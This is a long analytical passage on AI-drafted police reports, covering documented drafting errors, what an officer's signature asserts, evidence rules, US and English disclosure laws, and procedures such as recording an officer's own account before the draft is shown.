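A drafting tool that saves no time overall may still serve the purpose of the signature. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird think ADA produced drafts much faster but that officers then spent longer checking them. If officers use the time saved on writing to recall the event and compare it with the draft, they are doing what the signature is supposed to guarantee. The time stamps in Manchester cannot show whether officers there did this.

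A very large time saving would be more worrying. Reports in Manchester had taken an average of 55 minutes, so a saving of 82% would leave about ten. Reading an 800-word draft once at an ordinary speed takes more than three minutes, and the officer also has to enter data within those ten minutes. That leaves very little time to think back to the stop, let alone watch the footage. A department that tells officers to finish reports faster may therefore unintentionally encourage them to check less.

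Officers may also check drafts more carefully during a short trial than they will later. In the podcast, the former deputy police chief Christian Quinn warns that people watch a new tool closely and then become complacent. If he is right, a department whose trial found no time savings could see some a year later only because its officers were reading the drafts less carefully.

Adams expects that officers who review reports instead of writing them will remember less by the time of a trial. Friends still call Adams about incidents from almost ten years ago, and Adams often cannot recall the ones that someone else wrote up. This is only an anecdote. If Adams is right, though, these officers will be less able to answer questions about a sentence they left in the draft.

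### Errors that somebody caught

In December 2025, an AI-written report included the false claim that a police officer in Heber City, Utah, had turned into a frog. According to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), the officer's body camera had picked up dialogue from Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing at the scene. The police noticed the mistake, and Sergeant Rick Keel said it taught them the importance of correcting the reports. Keel also said the software saves six to eight hours a week.

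The frog, like the squirrel spies that Draft One can insert, was obviously wrong even to people who were not at the scene, so catching it is almost no evidence that officers catch plausible errors. A plausible error could arise the same way. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the software might have attributed an actor's threat to the suspect. An officer who had been busy searching another room might have assumed that the microphone had picked up something they missed.

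Prosecutors in King County worried about a more believable error. In a September 2024 memo, Chief Deputy Prosecutor Daniel Clark described a Draft One narrative that placed an officer at a scene where that officer had not been, according to Criminal Legal News. It is unclear who noticed, or whether anyone had already signed the report. An officer who had been there, or anyone who checked the dispatch records, would have had a good chance of catching it. But Clark warned, in a passage quoted by EFF (2024), that some errors are "so small that they will be missed in review".

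In 2026, officers in Lafayette, Indiana, complained about Form One, a newer Axon product that fills in police forms. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) summarises emails that Forbes obtained through a public records request. Form One got names and number plates wrong even when people had stated them clearly on camera. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the product. The officers caught these errors, but names and number plates are easy to check because the correct version usually exists elsewhere, such as on a driving licence.

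Users in Hertfordshire kept a log of details that ADA had made up. One draft described a man as having "a known history of violence", which nobody had mentioned in the interview. Another had a witness state that the weather was clear and that nothing had obstructed their view of two people outside a house, although the witness had not mentioned the weather or the view.

That last invention could matter a great deal in court, because it makes an identification seem more reliable than the witness's own words did. It would also be easy to sign, because a witness who had never thought about the weather might read the sentence, picture the people outside the house and decide that it must have been clear. The officer could see from the transcript that the witness had not said it, but the witness might be the only person who knew whether it was true.

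ADA could also change the meaning of something a witness actually said. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird compared two statements based on the same interview. In ADA's version, a man took the phone from the victim's hand and disconnected an emergency call, while in the officer's version he knocked the phone out of the victim's hand. Either version could be wrong. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird doubt that someone checking the AI text under time pressure would verify this detail.

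One officer in the pilot was confident that a finished statement "should never really come out as a misrepresentation", because both the officer and the victim read it. A second reader helps, but only the victim can compare the statement with the event. The officer was not present during the abuse and can compare it only with the interview. Officers were also ending the call before the statement was ready, although they were meant to stay in contact until the victim signed it. That gives the victim more time to forget the event and what they said about it.

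ADA's developers prevented many of the invented details as the pilot went on, and had a second version ready for testing when the evaluation was published. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird still consider subtle errors and omissions the biggest risk.

All these errors are known because someone noticed them. Suppose the drafts in one department contained 10 absurd errors and 40 plausible ones, and officers caught all the absurd errors but only a quarter of the plausible ones. The department would know of 20 errors, all corrected, and might conclude that its review was working perfectly, while 30 others remained in signed reports. The Boulder chief's statement that the department has seen no problems is consistent with excellent checking, but also with plausible errors going unnoticed.

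### The missing measurement

No published study has measured how much police officers change AI drafts, or how many of a draft's errors remain when they sign, so nobody knows whether the officer's review removes most of the errors or hardly any.

The main obstacle is that Draft One does not preserve the original draft by default. EFF found that it is often impossible to tell which parts of a report came from the AI and which from the officer. Axon points to its audit logs as a safeguard, but the examples that EFF obtained show little about how officers used the software. In Aurora, Colorado, officers typically copy the draft into a Word document, edit it there and transfer it to the records system, a police spokesperson told Westword. Draft One would not record those edits. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, one department could not reliably identify its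 AI-assisted reports because officers had mixed AI text with their own.

Researchers in hospitals could measure edits to AI-drafted clinical notes because they had both the drafts and the final versions. But a count of edits would not be enough for police reports, since it would not show whether officers had changed the false statements.

To measure how often officers correct errors in AI drafts, researchers would need to keep the draft, the signed report and the footage for a sample of incidents. People who had read neither text could first list what the footage showed. Comparing their list with both texts would show which of the draft's errors the officer had corrected and which new ones they had introduced. A sample of 200 draft errors would be enough to estimate, to within about seven percentage points, the share that remained in the signed reports. If police drafts contain errors as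 often as the medical notes that Fox and colleagues tested, researchers would need about 640 drafts to find that many. Most US police agencies are too small to evaluate these tools alone, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, but several could pool their reports.

This method would still miss errors about things the camera did not record, such as where the man's hand went during the night stop. Only staged incidents with extra cameras could reveal those errors.

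England may be the easiest place for a researcher to start. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird explain that when a case goes to court, police there have to disclose that a first transcript exists, provide any amended version, and disclose every version of the statement. A force that uses ADA should therefore already have the texts needed for a comparison. In one example, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird judged that a diligent officer might rework half of ADA's text to better reflect the victim's account, but they did not report how much officers changed in practice.

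## What a signature asserts and who can test it

An officer who signs a report could mean any of four things: "I wrote this", "I read this", "I believe this is true" or "I remember this". When officers wrote their own reports from memory, all four were usually true, so readers had little reason to ask which one the officer meant. An officer who signs an AI draft did not write most of it, and each of the other three claims may or may not be true.

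### Believing a sentence without remembering it

Suppose that two hours after the night stop, the officer no longer clearly remembers where the man's hand ended up. The officer remembers giving a command about the waistband, sees that the rest of the draft is right, and reasons that nobody gives that command unless someone is reaching. The officer concludes that the man reached into his waistband, and signs. The signature is honest, but the officer's belief comes from the draft and an inference rather than from any memory of the hand.

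Federal Rule of Evidence 602 lets ordinary witnesses testify only about things they know personally, so an officer who knows the colour of a car only from a draft should not testify to having seen that colour. Outside court, learning the colour from a draft would hardly matter, because people learn most of what they know from others.

The distinction also limits how the law can punish a false report. Federal perjury law applies to people who wilfully swear to something they do not believe, so an officer who believes the waistband sentence is not lying about the hand. If the officer signed Axon's default statement, the claim to recollect what that sentence describes would be false, but its falsity would be very hard to prove.

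### How a signed report is used at trial

Jurors seldom see a police report. The law firm Vista Criminal Law says that reports are generally inadmissible, but that officers use them to refresh their memories and defence lawyers use them to show that an officer's story has changed.

Under Rule 612, an officer who can't recall a detail on the stand may look at the report to refresh their memory and then testify from memory. The evidence is what the officer now remembers, not the report, although the other side may inspect the report and question the officer about it. This assumes that witnesses can tell a detail they now remember from one they have only read in the report, but research on source monitoring gives good reason to doubt that they can.

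If the report does not bring the memory back, Rule 803(5) may let the officer read it aloud to the jury as a "recorded recollection". This is an exception to the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered as evidence that they are true. For the exception to apply, the witness must once have known about the matter but no longer recall it well enough to testify fully and accurately. The witness must also have "made or adopted" the record while the matter was fresh in their memory, and the record must accurately reflect what they knew.

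An AI draft that an officer signs the same night probably meets the adoption condition, since the rule does not require witnesses to write the record themselves. A defence lawyer could argue that adopting a record means comparing it with memory, not just signing it, but the rule's text does not settle this.

Accuracy is the harder condition, because a judge usually has to take the officer's word for it. An officer who has forgotten the event can say only that they take care to write accurate reports. If an AI drafted the report, the officer can say only that they review drafts carefully, and nobody has measured how many errors such review removes. The exception also applies only once the officer's memory has failed, so by the time the jury hears the waistband sentence, the person best placed to contradict it no longer remembers enough to do so.

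A rule change could give signed reports more force. Under the existing federal rule, a jury can treat a witness's earlier contradictory statement as proof of what happened only if the witness made it under oath at a proceeding such as a hearing or deposition. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed allowing this for any earlier inconsistent statement by a testifying witness, from 1 December 2026 if the change received its final approvals. If the officer at the night stop then testified, correctly, that the hand never reached the waistband, a prosecutor could offer the signed report as evidence that it did. The jury would weigh the officer's memory against a sentence the software wrote, which the law would treat as the officer's own earlier statement.

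### The first rulings

In autumn 2026, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to decide before any trial how much weight to give an AI-assisted police report. A state trooper had arrested a driver for speeding and driving under the influence. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the trooper reported smelling alcohol, finding open containers and seeing six out of six signs of intoxication in sobriety tests. The report ended with a notice that the AI tool Truleo had helped generate it. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, quotes the rest of the notice, which said the content reflected the officer's "own observations and recollections" and that all the facts came solely from the officer's account.

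The commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, said the court could not "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations, and therefore could not find probable cause. Fenzel released the driver but did not rule out the case continuing.

The ruling was based on who wrote the report, although probable cause depended on whether the trooper had smelled the alcohol. If the trooper dictated an account to Truleo, the report may have relied more on memory than a typical Draft One report does. A recording of the dictation could have established that, but the notice could not.

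Fenzel soon received a Draft One report from police in Gilbert, Arizona, about a domestic disturbance. According to Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), Fenzel found no probable cause for felony assault because the report mentioned no specific threats and said the suspect had not moved toward the alleged victim. Fenzel did find probable cause for two misdemeanours, although the article describes both this case and the earlier one as refusals to find probable cause. Fenzel gave the report limited weight because it said so little about what the AI had contributed. The officer's signed statement that the report reflected their recollection did not remove the doubt about the AI's role. Both orders are preliminary decisions by one commissioner, so other courts need not follow them.

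*MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that county prosecutors had already emailed police agencies about disclosures. The prosecutors admitted that they did not know exactly what judges wanted, but offered a template. It states that the officer used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation. That could be true if the officer asked a chatbot to tidy some notes, but it would be misleading in a typical Draft One report, because the model selects the facts from a transcript. An officer who pasted in the template without thinking would be signing two unchecked statements, the report and the disclosure.

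In an earlier federal ruling, Judge Sara Ellis had footage to draw on. She found that an immigration agent in Chicago had given ChatGPT one sentence and several images and asked for a narrative about a use of force. HSToday's *AI Is Not a Witness* reports that the resulting account described things that had not happened. Ellis wrote in a footnote that using AI this way "undermines the credibility" of the reports and might explain their inaccuracy. Digital Watch's *AI use by US immigration agents sparks concern* adds that courts depend on an officer's personal recollection when they judge whether force was reasonable, and the agent's one sentence contained very little of it.

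### Why Rule 707 would not help

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply to AI evidence that a party offers without an expert, but only if a human giving the same evidence would have to testify as an expert. A facial recognition match is a typical example. The rule would probably not apply to the night stop, because an account of where a man put his hand is ordinary eyewitness evidence.

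The proposed rule is also far from becoming law. After mixed public comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May not to advance it and kept revising it. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for at least three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

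The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes treating statements by AI as hearsay, according to an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). No rule now squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Under Bellin's proposal, courts would start from the rule for witnesses who repeat what another person told them, and then ask whether an exception applies. The committee thinks hearsay law fits poorly because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine software.

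Bellin's approach is closer to the problem with signed drafts, since it concerns whose statement the court is hearing. But an officer who testifies in their own voice about the hand does not seem to be repeating a machine's output. Before a lawyer could object, someone would have to show that the sentence came from the software.

### When lawyers write for witnesses

Witnesses were signing statements drafted by other people long before language models existed. In English civil cases, a lawyer usually interviews the witness and drafts a statement, which the witness corrects and signs. The statement then serves as the witness's main evidence at trial.

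In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), a dispute about investment advice, Mr Justice Leggatt described how this process can change memory. The lawyer knows which details matter to the case. The witness reads documents, including some they never saw at the time, and the statement may go through several versions. Months later, the witness rereads it before testifying. Leggatt concluded that this fixes the statement's contents in the witness's mind, whether true or false, until their memory depends more on the text than on the original experience.

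Leggatt's solution was to base findings of fact on documents and known or probable facts, and to place little if any reliance on what witnesses recalled of conversations. The Court of Appeal later said in *Kogan v Martin* (2019) that this was not a general rule and that judges must consider all the evidence. Leggatt's approach could mislead judges if applied to police reports, because a report signed on the night of a stop looks like the kind of contemporaneous document he would trust, even if a language model wrote its key sentence.

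Since April 2021, Practice Direction 57AC has set rules for trial witness statements in England's Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial disputes. It warns that memory is malleable and that people may not notice when theirs has changed. Lawyers should ask open questions, prepare as few drafts as practicable and use the witness's own words where they can. They must also list the documents the witness consulted. Witnesses confirm that the statement contains only their own knowledge and recollection. They also confirm that, on important points, they have said how well they remember and whether documents refreshed their memory.

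Axon's default statement makes one claim about recollection for the whole report. Under the English rules, the officer at the night stop would have to say how well they remember the hand in particular, such as "I remember catching his wrist, but I am not sure how close his hand was." An English lawyer also normally hears from the witness before drafting, whereas Draft One can write the whole narrative before the officer has recalled anything.

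These rules do not cover police reports or criminal trials. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, has set up a working group to consider whether lawyers' use of AI to prepare court documents, including witness statements, needs its own rules.

### Why cross-examination needs the first draft

A defence lawyer who has the AI draft can show that the waistband sentence appeared there word for word. The transcript shows that the only mention of a waistband was the officer's own command. The lawyer can then ask what the officer saw, apart from what the software wrote. If the lawyer doesn't have the draft, the officer can say "I reviewed the report and it was accurate", and the lawyer has little evidence to challenge that.

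In July 2025, EFF found that the draft written by Axon's AI tool, Draft One, disappeared once the officer copied the text and closed the window, leaving no record of who wrote what. An Axon product manager had said at a roundtable that the company built the tool this way on purpose, to spare police and prosecutors extra "disclosure headaches". Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version they type. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, comes from two parties, Axon and the officer.

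The comparison with a word processor is reasonable for an officer's own revisions, but it doesn't justify discarding the text the officer started from. Axon has since added an option to keep the original draft, which departments have to turn on.

Criminal Legal News' *How AI Integration Used by Law Enforcement Fails the Public* reports that two defence lawyers in Palm Beach County, Florida, already cite the missing record when they challenge the credibility of officers' testimony. An officer who checked a draft carefully faces the same challenge and has no way to prove the draft was checked, so keeping drafts would also protect careful officers.

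A saved draft cannot show whether the officer checked the sentences left unchanged, and it can also harm an honest witness. In England, police draft statements for victims and other witnesses. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statement that described a woman's height and hair, although the interview had included no description of her. Even if the witness deletes such an invention before signing, the draft should go on the list of unused material that the prosecution discloses. The defence could then suggest that the witness had changed their account. The correction would be good evidence that the witness was paying attention, but a jury might take it as a sign of unreliability.

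Calder and colleagues also warn that software could make two officers' statements about the same incident nearly identical, which would let a defence lawyer suggest collusion. Saved drafts could help rebut that accusation by showing that the shared wording came from the model.

### What Utah and California require

Utah's *S.B. 180*, a 2025 law, requires a disclaimer on any police report written wholly or partly by generative AI. The author must also certify that they read the report and reviewed it for accuracy.

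California's law, in force since January 2026, goes further. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663* requires reports to state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence," and to name each program used. According to Counsel Stack, the officer signs to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report.

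Under the California law, a draft also does not count as an officer's statement. This should make it harder to hold an error deleted from a draft against an officer as something they once said, which is the danger Calder and colleagues describe in England.

The two US laws ask signers for less than Axon's default statement or the English commercial rules do.

| Statement | In the signer's own words | Has read it | Believes it is true | Remembers it |
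|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah certification | No | Yes | Implied | No |
| California verification | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Axon's default wording | No | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| English commercial witness statement | Yes, where practicable | Implied | Yes | Yes, and how well on important points |

An officer who trusted the draft about the waistband could honestly sign the Utah or California statement. These laws may be more realistic than Axon's wording, because they do not push officers to claim memories they lack. But a reader cannot learn from either signature whether the officer remembers the hand.

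California's retention rule has gaps too. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". This excludes any notes the officer typed beforehand, which are the closest thing to an unaided account in Draft One's workflow. If an officer generates several drafts and edits the third, the rule seems to preserve the first, which could exaggerate how much the officer changed. AW Attorneys' *SB 524* explains that the law covers narratives drafted automatically from camera recordings or dictation, so an officer who types notes into a public chatbot may not be covered.

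Disclosure at least makes AI-drafted reports easier to find. When EFF asked police agencies for lists of these reports, a keyword search turned up more than 3,000 from about four months at the Palm Beach County sheriff's office, which requires a notice on each one. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, which did not require a notice, said they could not produce a list. Another bill in the Utah Legislature, *S.B. 205* from 2026, would make agencies publish their AI policies and how they use certain settings. Defence lawyers could then find out whether a department had turned on the settings that plant errors in drafts or retain the drafts.

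### Answerable without being able to check

Andrew Ferguson distinguishes two views of what a police report is for. On the narrower view, it records an incident, so software that records incidents faster is an improvement. On the broader view, writing the report holds officers to account by making them justify their use of the state's power. If a model supplies the justification, the officer can sign a good explanation without having to think of one.

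Ferguson, in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, adds that more than 95% of US criminal cases end in plea bargains. The cross-examination that a first draft would improve therefore seldom happens.

Police departments reply that the signature keeps the officer answerable. After the first Arizona ruling, Raul Garcia, who represents the state police, said that the trooper "remains the author of the report" and is responsible for its accuracy. Department policy requires troopers to check the draft against body-camera footage and other evidence, and a supervisor must then review it. These checks are a stronger safeguard than a signature alone, and they answer part of Ferguson's concern, since an officer who expects to defend a justification in court has a reason to think it through, whoever first wrote it.

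But footage cannot confirm that the trooper smelled alcohol. The trooper has to rely on memory for that, and the threat of punishment does not make a memory clearer. The officer could check the waistband sentence only against a memory that the draft had not influenced, or a note made before reading the draft.

Supervisors also need evidence to hold officers to account. EFF worries that an officer accused of lying in a report could blame the AI and receive a lighter punishment. The signature makes the officer responsible for a false sentence, but the punishment may depend on whether the officer invented it or missed one the AI wrote. If the department has not kept the first draft, it may have only the officer's word for what happened.

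## Which procedures could keep the witness's account independent

Several procedures could give the officer an uninfluenced account to check the draft against, and others try to make officers read drafts more carefully. These procedures can protect the officer's memory before the draft appears, the officer's attention while reading it, or the evidence left afterwards, but few protect all three.

### Giving an account before seeing the draft

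In a recall-first procedure, the officer records an unaided account before seeing a draft, a transcript or any footage. With a drafting tool, it could work as follows:

1. The officer opens the report, but the software keeps the draft locked.
2. The officer thinks back to the scene, then says or types everything they remember, in their own order, noting anything they are unsure of.
3. The software saves this account with the time and prevents anyone from changing it.
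4. The software releases the draft, and the officer edits it with the saved account open beside it.
5. The department files the account, the original draft and the signed report together.

Psychologists have developed a version of the second step called the Self-Administered Interview, which witnesses complete without an interviewer. According to *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, they first picture what they saw and recreate what they thought and felt at the time, then work through prompts that do not suggest answers.

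In *The effect of response modality on witness statements* (Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), people watched a mock crime, and some then completed this interview, either aloud or by typing. Four days later, everyone read a news report containing false details, and three days after that they described the crime from memory. Those who had given an early account described the crime in more detail. Speaking took less time than typing and produced about as much correct information, so an officer could reasonably dictate the account from the car.

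Axon's product card, *Draft One*, advertises that one draft can draw on several officers' cameras. This makes the order even more important, because an officer who reads such a draft before giving their own account may absorb a colleague's observations along with the software's mistakes.

### When recalling first makes people easier to mislead

A more detailed memory can still pick up errors. In many experiments, people who recalled an event before reading a misleading account of it repeated more of the account's errors than people who had not recalled the event first. *Telling a good story* calls this retrieval-enhanced suggestibility.

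Thomas, Gordon and colleagues (2017) found in *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* that the timing of the final test matters. In each of two experiments, 132 young adults watched a 42-minute episode of the thriller *24*. A third then answered 33 questions about it while the others played Tetris. Afterward, everyone read a summary with 11 wrong details, such as a chloroform rag in place of a syringe.

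When the final test came straight afterwards, people who had answered the early questions gave the false version 34% of the time, compared with 23% for people who had played Tetris and read the same summary. In the second experiment, where the final test came 48 hours later, the early questions no longer increased these errors, and people who had answered them were more accurate overall (60% compared with 46%).

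The likely explanation, which *Retrieval practice enhances new learning* describes, is that recalling something helps people learn whatever they read next, including mistakes. In earlier experiments that Thomas and colleagues cite, people who had taken a test spent longer on sentences with misleading details. Their extra suggestibility disappeared when a second task distracted them. In 2017, another group took no early test but read a summary with the key details underlined in red text. They gave the false version 33% of the time, so drawing attention to the details did about as much harm as asking about them.

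Recalling first did harm after a delay of minutes in these experiments, but it should help after a delay of months. An officer signs the report within minutes of reading the draft and testifies months later, so recalling the event before reading could put more errors into signed reports even as it improves testimony.

Several conditions seem to separate the helpful results from the harmful ones. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, warning people about the misleading account and telling them to keep the two sources apart eliminated the harm. Delay is less dependable, since in another experiment people who had recalled first remained more suggestible after a week. This may be because they heard the misleading account as a recording and could not slow down over details, whereas officers can read at their own pace.

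How witnesses are asked to recall the event probably matters too. The 33 questions pointed to exactly the details that the summary later repeated or changed. An open request to describe everything gives fewer hints about what to look for.

The biggest difference may be whether the witness can look back at the early account. People in these experiments could not consult their earlier answers during the final test, so they relied on whichever version came to mind. In the experiment by Hope and colleagues, officers who wrote their own statements before conferring adopted none of the other officers' errors. Recall-first is therefore much safer if the officer's account stays on the screen.

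Draft One's option to add notes before the draft comes close to a recall-first procedure. Police in Campbell, California, had turned the option on, according to settings that EFF obtained. Axon describes the notes as "an informal memo for your eyes only". If Axon saved the notes and delayed the transcript-based questions until the officer had finished, Draft One would support most of the procedure.

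### Making officers read the draft

Required INSERT edits, minimum-edit rules and planted errors are all meant to keep the officer's attention on the draft, but none of them preserves an unaided account.

The waistband sentence has no INSERT prompt drawing attention to it. A minimum-edit rule covers the whole text, but Axon counts both deleted words and text that replaces a prompt towards the minimum. In a 300-word draft with a 10% minimum, an officer could meet the requirement by adding an address and cutting a wordy paragraph. EFF also reports that a bug let officers get around Draft One's safeguards on at least three occasions.

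Axon's software has a setting that plants errors in a draft as a test, but only after the officer moves the draft from the preview screen into the report. In Axon's examples, a criminal has to walk the plank in a community pool, and a game of rock-paper-scissors decides a suspect's fate. The software prevents the officer from filing the report until these sentences are gone, so every report filed under this setting has passed the test.

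Passing is weak evidence that an officer would catch a plausible error, because that takes memory and not just common sense. Suppose careful officers catch 99% of absurd errors and 70% of plausible ones, while careless officers catch 99% and 10%. Both kinds of officer are equally likely to delete an absurd error like the squirrels, so a supervisor can't use that deletion to tell them apart.

Officers do miss plausible errors. In a 2025 exercise at Carnegie Mellon University, described by the Federation of American Scientists, experienced officers tried to correct prewritten reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text and were not working on real cases. Judging by the description, they had not witnessed the incidents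 either, so officers checking their own reports might do better.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that departments could plant errors that AI is likely to make and monitor whether officers correct them. This would be a much better test, but in a real case it would also expose a witness to misinformation. An officer who overlooked a planted sentence about a hand going into the waistband might later remember seeing it, even if the software removed the sentence before filing. Realistic errors are safer in training, where a damaged memory cannot affect a trial.

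Nobody has published a count of how many agencies use these settings. Axon's chief executive conceded in 2024 that most agencies did not want the planted errors. In Colorado, Westword found that police in Arvada and Westminster had turned them off, while those in Frederick and Wheat Ridge used them. When a Wheat Ridge officer demonstrated the software to Denver7, it also prompted him to add things a camera can't pick up, such as smells.

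Departments have relaxed other safeguards too. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) describes the journalist Tekendra Parmar's investigation, which found that agencies had turned off tools showing which reports AI had written. Stanley quotes Axon executives saying that agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" on serious incidents. These examples do not give a national rate, but they suggest that departments often drop optional safeguards.

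Linking each sentence to its source in the recording could help more. Draft One puts the draft beside the transcript and video, but in the view Axon describes, the officer still has to find the relevant passage. A link from the waistband sentence would lead to the officer's own command, showing that nobody on the recording had described the man's hand. A hurried officer might still see the word "waistband" there and take it as confirmation. Links also can't reveal that the draft omits the officer catching the man's wrist, because no sentence in the draft would link to that moment.

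### Tools that ask questions or tidy the language

An officer could answer questions instead of editing a finished narrative. Some products already interview officers aloud, according to the Federation of American Scientists. To protect the officer's memory, the software should ask open questions, such as "What did you see him do with his hands?", rather than leading ones, such as "When did he reach into his waistband?" The open questions should come first because questions written from a transcript can repeat its mistakes.

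In the ChatCharlie study, giving an early account to a chatbot helped witnesses remember more. However, Zhou and colleagues found no memory advantage for a questioning version of GPT-4 over the default one. Neither study tested officers at work.

An interview tool is drafting again when it turns the answers into a narrative. In the Carnegie Mellon project, researchers entered into an AI system that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility, but gave no reason. The resulting report stated that the victim had refused to go. If the software keeps the officer's answers, the officer can at least check the report against them.

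Stanley proposes a more limited use of AI. The officer would record a spoken account, and software would transcribe it and perhaps do light cleanup. The department would keep the audio. This prevents an AI-written account from influencing the officer's memory and preserves good evidence of what the officer first said. The main risk is that the cleanup changes the meaning, for example by turning "went for his waistband" into "reached into his waistband". Software could reduce this risk by marking every word it changed.

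Such a report would lack details that only the recording captured, like the car colour in Sergeant Gilmore's draft. The officer could add those afterwards and state that they came from the recording.

### Comparing two finished accounts

A department can keep the benefits of both sources by having the officer and the software each write a complete account without access to the other's. Someone else then watches the parts of the recording where the accounts differ.

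After the night stop, the officer dictates, "His right hand was moving toward his waistband. I caught his wrist before it got there and told him not to reach." The software separately drafts "The man reached into his waistband" and leaves out the officer catching his wrist. A comparison program lists two differences, one about where the hand went and one about the officer's use of force. To catch the first, the program has to distinguish "toward" from "into".

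A reviewer then receives a timestamp and a neutral question, such as "What can you see or hear of the man's right hand?" The reviewer should not read either account first, because a written report can influence how people interpret footage. The video shows only a dark jacket, and the audio contains only the officer's command, so the reviewer can't say where the hand went, but can say that nothing in the recording supports "into".

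The final report gives the officer's version and states that it comes from memory and that the footage neither confirms nor contradicts it. The report treats the wrist the same way, unless the video shows it. The judge knows that the evidence about the hand comes from one witness, and a defence lawyer can question the officer about an account that no draft influenced.

The procedure takes staff time. Suppose a report contains 40 details, and the officer and the draft are as accurate as in the earlier model. They will disagree on about nine. If the officer takes five minutes to dictate an account and the reviewer takes two minutes per disagreement, each report needs 23 extra minutes. A department with 20 reports a day would need nearly eight hours, or about one full shift. If the reviewer checked only three disagreements per report, choosing those that affect the charge, the search or the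 use of force, the total would fall to under four hours.

These times are guesses, and real accounts also differ in what they leave out, which would add to the list. The comparison would also miss any detail that both accounts got wrong in the same way. A reviewer could look for such errors by checking a random sample of the statements the accounts agree on.

### Is contamination impossible to solve?

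The ACLU argues that some problems with AI-assisted police reports, including contamination of memory, are "not even theoretically solvable". It refers readers to Stanley's paper, whose argument has four main premises.

Two of them are well supported: later information can change a person's memory, and officers notice things a recording misses.

Stanley adds that an officer who sees the recording before giving a statement may lose some of those observations, as people did in the virtual-bar experiment. But an officer who gives a full account before seeing the recording has already put those observations on record.

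The last premise is that a report that just repeats the video adds no second source. This is fair if the officer signs the draft unchanged, but it doesn't apply if the file also contains the officer's unaided account.

The ACLU's conclusion therefore holds only if officers have to read the draft before giving their own account. Stanley's own paper shows that they don't, since it recommends taking their statements before they see any video and says that a recorded spoken account would solve "many of the issues".

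The ACLU could reply that a saved account does not protect the memory itself. An officer who records the stop accurately, then reads the draft, may still testify a year later that the hand went into the waistband. Recording an account first may not prevent this, which is a serious limitation. But a lawyer could confront the officer with the original account. The two-account procedure doesn't require the officer to see the draft, so a department could also avoid the problem by not showing it. The ACLU's claim is stronger as a criticism of how officers usually use Draft One than as a statement about what is possible in theory.

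### Keeping the savings

Departments have good reasons to want these tools. In one survey that the Federation of American Scientists cites, 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports. Departments that use the technology told Westword that it frees up 30 to 40% of an officer's time. Axon calculates that if eight officers each save an hour on paperwork, their agency gains the equivalent of an eight-hour shift, and it argues that less paperwork also reduces burnout.

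In *How AI is being used in police stations to help draft reports*, Duffy and Williams write that Scott Brittingham, a Fort Collins officer, says a report that once took 45 minutes now takes ten. He can use the time saved to answer more calls. Jason Lucas, an Oklahoma City detective, told the COPS Office that the software had improved his own writing.

If Brittingham's figures are typical, a five-minute account would reduce the time saved from 35 minutes to 30. If the true saving is close to zero, as the trial in Manchester suggests, recall-first would make reports take longer than they did before AI. Some of those five minutes would replace work officers already do, because they have to add what they saw to an audio-based draft. A department could start with cases involving arrests, searches or force, where an officer's perception matters most.

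The Federation of American Scientists wants the US Justice Department to fund research on accuracy, training, costs and quality control, since about three-quarters of police agencies have fewer than 25 officers. It recommends that departments introduce AI in stages, starting with lower-risk reports such as traffic incidents, and that each report disclose what AI did and what information it used. Under its proposal, each department would decide whether officers may see AI text before writing their own observations.

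According to the memo, Boulder tried checking quality by comparing AI-assisted reports with video each month, and Oklahoma City tried comparing them with reports that officers had written. Boulder's method can find errors that the footage exposes, but it can't catch an error about something the camera missed, such as a hand. Comparing reports as Oklahoma City did can show whether the AI-assisted ones are better or worse on average, but not whether officers are still contributing what they remember.

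### An experiment that would compare the designs

Researchers could also compare these procedures using the staged stop with hidden cameras suggested earlier to distinguish deference from contamination. They would randomly assign officers to four groups.

| Group | Before any draft appears | While preparing the report |
|---|---|---|
| Draft-first | Nothing | Edits the draft |
| Recall-first, account hidden | Records an unaided account | Edits the draft without seeing the account |
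| Recall-first, account visible | Records an unaided account | Edits the draft beside the account |
| No AI | Nothing | Writes the report unaided |

Each draft would contain six plausible errors, some about things on the recording and some about things only the officer saw. The researchers would count the errors left in the signed report, the correct statements the officer wrongly changed, and the true details the officer added. They would also time each stage, because officers will not keep using a procedure they find too slow.

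Six weeks later, the officers would describe the stop again without their reports. They would learn of the errors only after giving this second account, and would then answer questions for payment. The group that didn't use AI would show how much officers forget or misremember without it.

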